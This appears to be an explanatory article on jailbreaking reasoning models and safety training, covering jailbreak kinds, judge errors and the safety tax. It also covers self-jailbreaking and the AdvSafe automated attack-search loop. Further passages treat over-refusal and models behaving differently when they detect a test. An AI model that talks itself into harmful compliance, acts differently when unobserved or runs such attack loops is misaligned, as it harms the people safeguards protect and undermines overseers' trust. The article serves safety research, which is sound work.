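# Teaching reasoning models to understand attacks: threat comprehension and adversarial safety training

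## Reasoning models, jailbreaks and how safety is measured

Developers train language models to withhold some kinds of help, such as instructions for building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model give that help anyway. The usual countermeasure is to train the model on more harmful requests paired with refusals. Some researchers now also want models to have threat comprehension, the ability to identify the harm a request aims at and how the request hides it, and to use both in deciding how to answer. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) try to teach this ability with AdvSafe, a method in which a strong model explains successful attacks.

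### What a reasoning model produces

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and published the model itself, so anyone could test or retrain it. Much of the safety research therefore uses R1 or its "distillates", smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

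Write $x$ for the prompt, $r$ for the reasoning trace, $y$ for the final answer and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The model samples

$$(r, y) \sim p_\theta(r, y \mid x) = p_\theta(r \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

The right-hand side only records the order of writing, but that order matters for safety because the model has $r$ in front of it when it writes $y$. A trace that drifts towards compliance therefore makes a harmful answer more likely. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in R1, which refused when it concluded in its trace that a request was unsafe, but not when it never considered whether the request was safe or judged it acceptable.

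### Three ways to train for safety

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt and the text it should have written, then adjusts the weights to make that text more probable. For a harmful prompt $x_{\text{harm}}$ and a prewritten refusal $y_{\text{safe}}$, the training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{harm}}}\big[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x_{\text{harm}})\big].$$

The loss on an example is about 4.6 if the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if it gives it a probability of 0.9. The loss doesn't depend on why the prompt is harmful, so the model can lower it by relying on any feature of the prompt that predicts refusal, including a superficial one.

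Teacher-student training uses the same loss with a different target. A teacher, usually a stronger model, generates a reasoning trace and a safe answer for the harmful prompt, $(r_{\text{safe}}, y_{\text{safe}}) \sim p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{harm}})$. The student then learns to assign high probability to the whole sequence, including the trace. How much the student can learn depends on the teacher's output, which tends to give a generic reason for refusing when the request is obviously harmful.

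In reinforcement learning nobody writes a target. The model produces its own attempts, a judge (a model that labels or compares answers for harm, refusal or helpfulness) gives each one a reward $R$, and training seeks

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(r,y)\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x, r, y)\big].$$

DeepSeek trained R1 with a variant called group relative policy optimisation, in which the model writes several attempts at the same prompt and the update favours those that score above the group's average. The designer decides whether $R$ depends on the trace or only on the answer. If it depends only on the answer, the trace can contain anything that leads to a good score. The model also learns any mistakes the judge makes.

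### Jailbreaks by kind

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the hazard (the harm that would result) from the attack (the mechanism that gets the model to produce it). Any mechanism can produce the same hazard, and most of the literature covers a handful of mechanisms.

Some jailbreaks put the request in a fictional or hypothetical frame, so that the model treats the harmful content as part of a story or a role. Others come from an automated search, in which an attacker model rewrites a seed prompt (the plain request), reads the target's reply and tries again, often guided by a score. A third kind uses strings of tokens that no person would write. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known version, in which an optimisation procedure looks for a single string that makes models comply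 with many harmful requests. Attacks can also be spread over several turns of conversation, with each message harmless on its own. In their survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that multi-turn attacks by people are much more successful than automated single-message attacks.

Any of these attacks can be transferred, meaning prepared against another model and reused unchanged, or adaptive, meaning developed against the defended model itself. Two 2026 tests of commercial models show that this difference can lead to very different verdicts. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran fixed attacks on flagship models from four developers in July, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one high-risk domain. They found many universal attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1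 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and includes attacks that search against the target. The two attack families used on all its targets succeeded 2.72% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8, and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The two results for Fable 5 are compatible, because a model can have no single weakness that works across a domain and still sometimes fail against a persistent search.

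### Counting harmful answers

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, as decided by a judge:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful answers}}{\text{harmful prompts}} \times 100\%.$$

If a model receives 400 harmful prompts and the judge marks 57 of its answers as harmful, the rate of harmful answers is 57/400 = 14.25%. Shen and colleagues report this rate for their main trained model on the HarmBench benchmark. A lower rate means a safer model. With 400 prompts, the margin of error from chance alone is about 3.4 percentage points either way, so a two-point gap between methods is weak evidence that one is safer.

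Four sets of harmful prompts recur in this research:

- *HarmBench* (2024) set out to make attacks and defences comparable. Its first release tested 18 attack methods on 33 models, and it comes with its own trained classifier for judging the answers.
- StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, asks for specific harmful information and scores how useful the answer would be to someone who wanted it. Its creators found that jailbreaks which get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so a reply can sound compliant and contain little.
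- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), contains plain and disguised prompts, and for each sort both harmful and harmless ones. It is mainly a training set, with a separate part for testing.
- AdvBench came with the 2023 work on optimised strings. It consists of about 500 harmful instructions (recent users count 520), and an answer counts as a success for the attacker if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply.

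An incompetent but willing answer counts as a full success under AdvBench's original criteria but is close to a failure under StrongREJECT's. Researchers also often use a benchmark's prompts with a different judge, as Shen and colleagues did on all four benchmarks with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta.

The judge's error rates can greatly change the result in the worked example. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the purpose had a precision of 0.835 (the share of its flags that humans agreed with) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of truly harmful answers that it caught). At those rates, about 48 of the 57 flags are right and the true number of harmful answers is about 49, or 12%. General chat models prompted to act as judges had recalls from 0.06 to 0.65. The judge with the lowest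 recall would catch about three of the 49, so the tested model would appear to fail about 1% of the time. These estimates are rough because precision depends on how common harmful answers are, but the gap between judges is far larger than most differences between defences.

Judges can also overstate attack success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this error when it audited model judges against 6,442 human-checked samples, and the judges were on average barely better than chance in adversarial settings. Maple and colleagues also found that their judges too often called safe answers unsafe. Comparing attack success rates from papers that used different judges is therefore nearly useless. Comparisons within one paper are better, but they can still mislead because some attacks produce answers that fool a particular judge more often than others do.

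### Why reasoning models raised new concern

Zhou and colleagues gave harmful prompts to R1 and to R1-70b, a distilled model built on Meta's Llama 3.3, and had GPT-4o judge the traces and final answers separately. The traces were less safe than the answers on all four benchmarks where they compared the two. On a set of jailbreak prompts, 33.2% of R1's answers were safe but only 18.9% of its traces. For R1-70b the figures were 28.7% and 15.3%. R1's gap was much smaller on ordinary policy-violating requests, where 51.6% of answers and 48.5% of traces were safe. In the worst cases, the trace contained useful harmful detail before the model identified the problem at the end and refused, so a user who could read the trace would still get that detail.

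They also found that R1-70b was less safe than the Llama model it came from on all four benchmarks of harmful requests that did not involve a jailbreak. When a reasoning model and a comparable ordinary model both gave an unsafe answer, the reasoning model's answer was more helpful to the person asking.

R1 is an early model, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that its makers may have done too little safety training. The best check on newer systems is *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which scored traces and answers from 15 reasoning models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on some 41,000 prompts each. Two judges rated every text from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles. Traces scored worse than answers for all 15 models, but the largest gap, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was only 0.028 of a point. Most texts scored near the bottom of the scale, and the serious failures came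 mainly from a few small open models, including two R1 distillates. Traces are still less safe than answers, as the 2025 study found, but the gap is smaller, at least for the strongest systems.

Part of any gap may also come from the judges. Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, had five people label the traces and answers to 100 prompts, and ran six automated judges on the same texts. Every judge was less accurate on traces, by 5 to 24 percentage points; GPT-4o's accuracy was 90% on answers and 85% on traces. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 safety classifiers, gives similar evidence. A trace may mention a danger in order to reject it, which even people find hard to label. A five-point loss of accuracy probably can't explain all of R1's fourteen-point gap on jailbreaks, but it could easily obscure gaps as small as those of the newer models.

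Yun and colleagues also counted the combinations of safe and unsafe traces and answers in a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillate. On StrongREJECT, 25.2% of its responses had an unsafe trace and a safe answer, 52.1% had an unsafe trace and an unsafe answer, and only 1.3% had a safe trace and an unsafe answer. Nearly all its unsafe answers therefore followed unsafe reasoning, which is a good argument for aiming safety training at the trace.

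Reasoning models can resist attacks well. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) attacked 32 open models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, and the three that held up best were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. The R1 distillates were among the weakest. (The paper's attack success rate counts a response as harmful if either the trace or the answer is, so it runs higher than an answer-only rate.) Li and colleagues attribute the top three models' resistance to their ability to reflect mid-trace. The effect of reflection is hard to separate from the effect of safety training, because outsiders can't see how much of it each developer did.

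Zhou and colleagues found three kinds of failure in R1's reasoning traces under jailbreak, and the differences matter for training. In some traces, the model identified the danger but continued anyway, a pattern close to what other researchers call self-jailbreaking. In others, it flagged the request as suspicious but then accepted the disguise. In the rest, the reasoning did not mention safety.

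### The safety tax and over-refusal

Safety training can damage a reasoning model's ability to reason. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, which had already gone through reasoning training, on 1,000 safety examples in one of two styles. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short fixed thought and a refusal. SafeChain supplies long reasoning traces written by a teacher model. The reasoning score is the average over three benchmarks of mathematics and science questions, and the harmful score is the percentage of harmful answers to 1,000 unseen harmful questions.

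| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| Then SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Reasoning training raised accuracy by almost 23 points and more than tripled the harmful score. Refusal training then removed nearly all the harm but left accuracy lower than it had been before reasoning training. Safety training on long reasoning traces instead lowered accuracy by only 7 points but removed only about half the harm. The averages are noisy because one of the three benchmarks, the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, has just 30 problems, but accuracy fell on all three.

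*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before to after safety training, $\max(0, \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta))$, where $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$ is the performance before and $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)$ the performance after. The tax for DirectRefusal is 30.91 points.

It is less clear whether the safety tax is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on a 32-billion-parameter R1 distillate, where training on SafeChain lowered the score on the science benchmark GPQA by only about one point. They suspect the drop was small because SafeChain's traces came from a closely related model, so the student had less to unlearn. The training also improved safety only a little, lowering the harmful score from 50.70 to 42.10.

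The other common drawback is over-refusal, refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The standard test is *XSTest* (2023), whose 250 safe prompts use alarming words or touch on sensitive themes in harmless ways. *XSTest* attributes the problem to models' oversensitivity to particular words. Zhou and colleagues found that R1-70b declined to discuss a fictional character's criminal record, as if the request raised a privacy concern. Overall rates of full refusal were modest, at 3.2% of the safe prompts for R1 and 7.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was also much safer than R1 on harmful requests.

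A low attack success rate means little without an over-refusal rate, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In MLCommons tests of eight open models, known jailbreak techniques raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the same requests in plain words. Maple and colleagues list several possible causes, including errors by the judges and the models having learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. A model that had learned this would also refuse the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak that resemble jailbreaks.

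## What it means for a model to understand a threat

Threat comprehension is the ability to understand what makes a request dangerous. A model may lack it even if it refuses anything resembling a jailbreak. The ability has four parts, which an example helps to separate. Suppose a user asks for a scene from a novel in which a fraudster reads out the email he sent to a bank's customers.

1. Seeing the harm. The scene would contain a working phishing email that anyone could copy and send.
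2. Seeing the disguise. The fraud arrives as fiction.
3. Explaining why the disguise could work. People write crime novels all the time and models rightly help them, so this request looks like many that deserve a yes. But the email would fool customers just as well outside the novel.
4. Letting this decide the answer. The model might write the scene and keep the email vague, or refuse if the user insists on the full text.

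A model that understands a threat should sometimes give a partial answer instead of refusing, and it should answer in full when an alarming request turns out to be harmless. AdvSafe tries to teach this with three-part written explanations of successful attacks.

Other abilities are easily mistaken for threat comprehension. A model may refuse a request only because it contains an alarming word. A classifier that labels the phishing request harmful has at most the first part of comprehension, since the label doesn't identify the harm or how the novel hides it. A model can also recite a policy against fraud in its trace without working out whether the policy covers the request, which is the step the novel makes difficult.

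*RAPO* (2026) suggests why a brief remark about danger may not be enough. It treats each step of a trace as a pair $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a concept, such as fraud, and $y_i$ is a judgement of it, such as "harmful". Steps unrelated to safety have no judgement. On this account, the model infers how to treat the original request from the pairs already in its trace, much as it would learn a task from examples in a prompt. If the request is complex and the trace is long, one or two such pairs give the model little information about how to treat the request.

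Evidence from agents (models that act through software tools) also suggests that noticing a risk is not enough to make them act safely. *AURA-Eval* (2026) grades an agent's reasoning on a scale from no awareness of risk to working out the consequences. In scenarios with no safe way to finish the task, GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the top of the scale in 58–67% of cases, but about 20% of frontier models' outputs showed no awareness. Unsafe rates fell by 33 to 67 percentage points across the frontier models as the reasoning deepened, most sharply between shallow noticing and explicit assessment. The evaluation did not assign depth of reasoning at random, so some of that fall may come from scenarios where the right action was easier to see.

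### Four cases

Recognising harm and refusing can come apart in either direction, which gives four cases for a harmful request.

| | Refuses | Complies |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm | The result developers want, though something else may have caused the refusal | Knowledge of the harm is present, and something overrides it |
| Does not recognise the harm | Safe by habit or luck, so a change of wording may undo it | A gap in knowledge or attention |

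The bottom right case is the simplest, and better information about the danger might fix it. *More Sail than Ballast* describes a similar failure in which models, asked a legitimate question about the chemistry of a chemical weapon, worked through its synthesis in the trace without recognising the risk.

Researchers rarely count these four cases directly. Yun and colleagues sorted responses by whether the trace and the answer were unsafe, so a trace that names the danger and then plans the harmful answer would probably count as unsafe. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a trace as safe if any sentence shows awareness of the harm, or if a classifier finds the whole trace safe. Under that rule, the same response has a safe trace and an unsafe answer, which the metric treats as deceptive. So the 1.3% of responses that Yun and colleagues found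 with a safe trace and an unsafe answer can't be used to estimate how often models recognize a threat without refusing.

*SafeRBench* (2025) scores awareness of the user's intention separately from the risk level of the answer, which is closer to what the four cases need. But it averages intention awareness with five other indicators into a single safety awareness score, so a model can score well overall and still be poor at recognizing the user's intention.

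### Recognition without refusal

Reasoning models can reason their way to a harmful answer without help from the user. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied this in nine open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including three versions of s1.1 and two R1 distillates. The models' developers had trained them to reason using harmless material, mainly mathematics, science and code, through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

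Yong and Bach gave each model the 313 StrongREJECT prompts in plain form and had GPT-5 score the answers from 1 to 5, counting anything above 1 as harmful. This standard is strict because a mostly useless answer with one real detail scores 2. The models these nine were built from gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, but the rate rose to between 60% and 95% after reasoning training.

GPT-5 also searched the traces for self-jailbreaking, meaning sentences in which the model justifies going ahead with a request it has understood to be harmful. Often the model assumes an innocent purpose that the user never mentioned, or treats the request as hypothetical. On 250 traces that Yong and Bach labelled by hand, GPT-5 detected self-jailbreaking with 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall. Depending on the model, 20–60% of the harmful answers followed at least one such sentence. The other harmful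 answers, which are the majority for some models, need another explanation.

The developers didn't teach this habit directly. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's 1,000 training examples for typical phrases, such as "maybe the user", and found none of the common ones.

Yong and Bach give two pieces of evidence that the models still understood the requests were harmful. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether each prompt was safe, three of the models called 95–99% of the prompts unsafe. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The definition of self-jailbreaking that GPT-5 applied already requires the model to have understood the harm, so the first figure was likely to be high. Every StrongREJECT prompt is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100% on the second. The traces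 are better evidence. In one, s1.1 states that credit card theft is a serious crime and then explains how to commit it.

To find out what changes inside the model, Yong and Bach used directions in its activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. They gave the Qwen model underneath s1.1-7B pairs of opposite instructions, such as always to help and always to decline, and took the difference between its average activations in the two conditions. This gave them a direction for compliance, and a similar procedure gave them one for perceived harm. The score at layer $l$ is the projection of the activation $h_l$ on the direction $v_l$,

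$$\frac{\langle h_l, v_l \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert},$$

where $V$ joins the direction vectors of all layers, so that scores from different layers are comparable.

On harmful prompts, s1.1-7B had a far higher compliance score than the Qwen model even before it had written any reasoning. Across 102 hand-labelled cases, a self-jailbreaking sentence then raised compliance by a further 3.1 and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. When Yong and Bach stopped the model at that point and made it rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, the changes were −0.2 and 0.1, which are indistinguishable from zero. Since everything before the sentence was identical, the excuse must have caused the shift. In a separate experiment, they added the perceived-harm direction back into the activations just after the excuse. The more strongly they added it, the more often the model refused.

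One weakness of the perceived-harm measure is that its starting level depends on how the direction is computed. Yong and Bach computed it from the tokens of the models' responses and, separately, from the tokens of the prompts. Before reasoning began, the harmful prompts seemed to register as safe in both models with the first method and as very unsafe with the second. Perceived harm dropped at self-jailbreaking sentences with both methods, so the changes are more trustworthy than the starting level.

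If the drop is real, the model recognises the harm early in its trace but has partly stopped doing so by the time it answers, so "recognition without refusal" does not quite describe self-jailbreaking. Recognition would then have to last to the end of the trace to be of any use.

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with only 50 safety reasoning traces from STAR-1 added to its 1,000 ordinary examples. Its attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on the two reasoning benchmarks they used, and a Llama model trained the same way went from 81.7% to 8.1%. But about 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking. The model had become less compliant, so its excuses no longer led to harmful answers. This looks more like a stronger inclination to refuse than better comprehension. Yong and Bach tested harmful answers and reasoning accuracy,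 neither of which would reveal a rise in over-refusal.

Retraining on 50 STAR-1 examples was also less effective against disguised requests. The retrained models still gave harmful answers to 19.7% and 24.6% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, and using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples worked about as well as using the 50. In each STAR-1 trace, a model sorts a plainly harmful request into a category, recalls a usage policy and argues that the request violates it. Training on these traces teaches a model to name the harm but little about recognizing hidden harm, and Yong and Bach conclude that safety training needs adversarial examples.

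### Refusal without recognition

A model can also give a safe answer when it has misunderstood the danger or hasn't identified it at all. Baihui Zheng, Boren Zheng and colleagues (2025) call this superficial safety alignment and test for it in *Beyond Safe Answers: A Benchmark for Evaluating True Risk Awareness in Large Reasoning Models*, a different paper from the one by Yun and colleagues with the same main title. Their benchmark has 2,000 requests, each with a written explanation of what is risky about it. Of these, 1,200 contain several risks, and a model may notice only the most obvious. Another 600 contain a risk that is easy to miss, and 200 mix a real risk with something harmless that looks alarming.

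Each model answers every request five times. GPT-4o judges whether each answer is safe and, separately, whether the reasoning trace correctly identifies all the risks. Its judgments matched the majority verdict of five human experts on 93.7% of 2,000 responses. The best of the 19 models in the original study identified the risks correctly 38.0% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first among the 23 models on Zheng and colleagues' later leaderboard. The table gives percentages for that model, R1 and the smallest Qwen3 model.

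| Model | Safe answers | All risks correct | Several risks | Subtle risk | Harmless lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.28 | 54.57 | 40.05 | 84.00 | 53.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.63 | 37.98 | 20.78 | 67.47 | 52.70 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.09 | 5.88 | 2.07 | 7.10 | 25.10 |

The gap between the first two columns overstates the problem. Zheng and colleagues kept a request only if at least three of five reasoning models, including R1, had failed on it, so the scores describe behaviour on requests chosen for being hard. The scores also depend heavily on requests with several risks, which make up 60% of the benchmark. If someone asks for help with two crimes, a model that refuses because of only the first has a good reason to refuse, but its trace scores zero. R1 did much better where there was a subtle risk to find. Missing the second crime would matter if the user later asked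 only about that one, but the benchmark has no follow-up questions, so it can't be used to measure how often that goes wrong. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Models that identified risks more accurately also gave safer answers. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that safety depends on sound reasoning, but model size could also explain the correlation, because the larger models tended to be better at both.

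Their training experiment shows that the two abilities can improve by very different amounts. They fine-tuned six Qwen3 models on STAR-1, the same data that Yong and Bach used. Qwen3-0.6B's share of safe answers rose from 41.09% to 80.52%, but its share of correct accounts of the risk rose only from 5.88% to 17.30%. The four largest models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had little room to improve on safety because more than 95% of their answers were already safe. Their share of correct accounts rose by 2 to 6 points, more than their share of safe answers did, but none got above 37%. All four also did worse on harmless lookalikes, where the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 49.8%. Adding safety rules to the prompt raised both scores for all five models that Zheng and colleagues tried, but it also sometimes made the models too cautious about harmless content.

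An ordinary chat model may need little knowledge to answer safely. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the superficial part of alignment, which only changes how a model picks its final words. Full alignment cut the Mistral model's share of harmful answers on AdvBench from 92% to 6%, and the superficial part alone cut it to 12%. The superficial part recovered less of the gain on questions that test factual knowledge, so alignment isn't entirely a matter of wording. AdvBench's requests are blunt, though, and answering a disguised request safely might take more knowledge. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* reports that models that appear aligned often fail to verify the safety of their own answers.

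### Harm and refusal inside the model

If recognising harm and refusing are different abilities, a model's activations should represent them differently. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the fixed template that follows it, just before the model starts to reply.

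At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. A harmful request that the model went on to accept sat with the other harmful ones. At the end of the template they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the same request now sat among the accepted ones. Averages over the groups then gave two directions,

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{accepted}},$$

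the first measured at the end of the request and the second at the end of the template. The two point in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean the same direction.

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to the activations for a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions have different meanings. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model after each request whether the prompt could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". The right answer for a harmless request is "No", which also sounds like a refusal. Adding the harm direction switched the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". This means the refusal direction changed only how readily the model refused, and not its judgement of the request, as the harm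 direction did.

This separation helps explain several failures. When Llama 2 over-refused, its activations at the end of the request still grouped it with harmless requests. Persuasion attacks sometimes moved a harmful request to the harmless side. Optimised strings and jailbreak templates mostly weakened the refusal signal, in some cases leaving the model's judgement of harm intact. A model fooled by persuasion has failed to recognise the disguised harm. A model that complies even though its judgement of harm is intact lacks the fourth part of comprehension, and more information about the danger would probably not help.

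Fine-tuning the models on up to 400 examples of accepted harmful requests led them to start complying but barely changed the harm signal. This was a small amount of training on small models, none of them reasoning models. However, Yong and Bach found a similar separation in the reasoning model s1.1, where the compliance and perceived-harm directions also had a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

A harm signal in a model's activations falls far short of comprehension. It could reflect little more than the topic of the request, and it contains no explanation of how an attack's disguise works. It does show that measuring how often a model refuses is different from measuring whether it recognizes harm.

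The distinction matters for another explanation of why reasoning models fail. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict whether a model will refuse, then applied it at every point in the trace. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high through most of the trace, and fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Disabling about 3% of them brought attack success rates below 10%.

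Yin and colleagues take the long plateau as proof that the model has recognised the harm. But their probe predicts refusal, which Zhao and colleagues' results suggest is a poor proxy for recognition. Still, a late collapse is different from the mid-trace excuses in self-jailbreaking, and both teams worked on the same two models distilled from R1. The collapse might explain some of the harmful answers that came without any excuse, but nobody seems to have tested this.

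### The same words from two people

Suppose a chemistry teacher and someone planning to hurt people send a model the same question about which household products give off toxic gas when mixed. Because the model's output depends only on the input $x$, its distribution over traces and answers, $p_\theta(r, y \mid x)$, is identical for both. Training cannot make it help the teacher and refuse the other person unless something else in the input differs.

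What the model can estimate is the mix of people who send that text. Let $q$ be the share who plan harm, $b$ the benefit of an answer to each honest sender, and $d$ the damage that the answer adds for each harmful one. Answering does more good than harm when

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,d.$$

If one sender in 1,000 plans harm, the model should answer as long as $d$, the damage from answering that sender, is less than 999 times $b$, the benefit to each of the others. For a question about which household products are dangerous to mix, $d$ is small because warning labels already give this information. The model can reduce the damage further by naming the products to keep apart without giving quantities, which preserves most of the benefit. For instructions to make a nerve agent, $d$ is enormous, and the model should refuse even a teacher.

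"The harm a request aims at" has to mean the harm the requested answer could do, because the model usually can't know the sender's private purpose. Sometimes the text reveals that purpose, for example by naming a victim. A claim to be a teacher is much weaker evidence because anyone can type it. Such a claim makes a harmless purpose more likely only if teachers make it more often than people planning harm do. It would be stronger evidence if a school ran the model for its staff and said so in its instructions to the model.

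In self-jailbreaking, a model may reason that the user could be a security professional, which is true of some people who send the same text. Its mistake, which is more specific than a lapse of attention, is to treat that possibility as settled and answer as if nobody else sends the text.

A model often can't tell from the text whether there is a real user. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning models sometimes change their behaviour when they detect a test, and may comply more readily with harmful prompts if there seem to be no real consequences. This is risky when a model can't check whether it is being tested, because an answer written for a test is just as usable outside it.

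### Whether the trace shows what the model relied on

A test that looks for comprehension in the trace assumes that the written reasoning is connected to the answer. One way to check is to add a hint to a question and, when the model's answer follows the hint, see whether the trace mentions it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models that had used a hint often mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases. If a model can leave out a hint that determined its answer, it can also leave out the superficial feature that triggered a refusal and give a plausible account of the danger instead.

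A reasoning trace can also describe a threat correctly without changing what the model does. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) describes models that identify malicious intent when they first restate the request but still produce harmful steps later. *Mind the GAP* counts similar cases in agents, where the trace contains explicit language about risk but the agent makes the forbidden tool call anyway. It detects this language by matching word patterns, so it will miss cases where the agent recognizes the risk in unexpected wording.

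But there is good evidence that a model's reasoning affects its answer. Zhou and colleagues found that R1's answers usually followed the conclusion in its reasoning trace. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, it refused more often. Yong and Bach's rewriting experiment gives more specific evidence, because changing one sentence changed the model's internal state. They didn't measure whether the final answer also changed, though the steering experiment makes that likely.

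The trace probably influences the answer in these models, but it doesn't fully record the other influences. A correct explanation in the trace is therefore evidence for the first three parts of threat comprehension but only weak evidence for the fourth. Testing the fourth requires changing the request and checking the answer. If the phishing request still uses the novel as a pretext but no longer asks for the harmful email, the model should help. If it asks for the same email under a different pretext, the model should still withhold the email.

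## AdvSafe: turning successful attacks into training explanations

AdvSafe is meant to get better explanations from the teacher than the generic reasons it gives for refusing blunt requests. Shen and colleagues argue that a teacher has something worth explaining only when a prompt's disguise is good enough to fool a strong model. They therefore have an agent find successful attacks and then have a teacher explain how each one works, and they call the method dual-adversarial because of these two steps.

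### Finding attacks that work

The search starts from 1,000 seed prompts. These are plain harmful requests from STAR-1, the dataset that Yong and Bach used to retrain s1.1-7B. To build it, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025, *STAR-1*) gathered about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources, removed near-duplicates to leave 40,961, and had R1 write a policy-based trace and answer for each. They kept the 2,368 examples that GPT-4o gave full marks and cut those to 1,000, balanced across eight categories of harm. Shen and colleagues use the requests without the traces.

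For each seed prompt $q$, an attacker model writes a disguised version $x^{(t)}$ and sends it to a target model, which returns an answer $y^{(t)}$. A scorer model compares the answer with the original request and returns a mark $s^{(t)}$ from 1 to 10, along with written feedback $f^{(t)}$:

$$(s^{(t)}, f^{(t)}) = \mathcal{M}_{\text{score}}(q, x^{(t)}, y^{(t)}).$$

The attacker writes its next attempt with everything tried so far in front of it:

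$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathcal{M}_{\text{attack}}\big(q, x^{(0:t)}, y^{(0:t)}, s^{(0:t)}, f^{(0:t)}\big).$$

It can look up one of 17 general strategies in a toolbox, such as a fictional frame, or revise its last attempt directly. The search stops at the first attempt whose mark is above a threshold:

$$x^* = x^{(t^*)}, \qquad t^* = \min\{t : s^{(t)} > 8.5\}.$$

The scorer gives marks in half points, so an attack needs at least a 9. A 9 means full compliance, with detailed and usable harmful content. Answers that are specific and harmful but hedged or incomplete get 7 to 8.5, and refusals get 2 or less.

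Each seed initially gets up to 20 tries. In the published run, 998 of the 1,000 seeds succeeded within that limit, taking 3.08 tries on average. Of these, 289 succeeded on the first try, and the slowest took 19. The algorithm kept retrying the other two seeds, with no fixed limit, until they succeeded.

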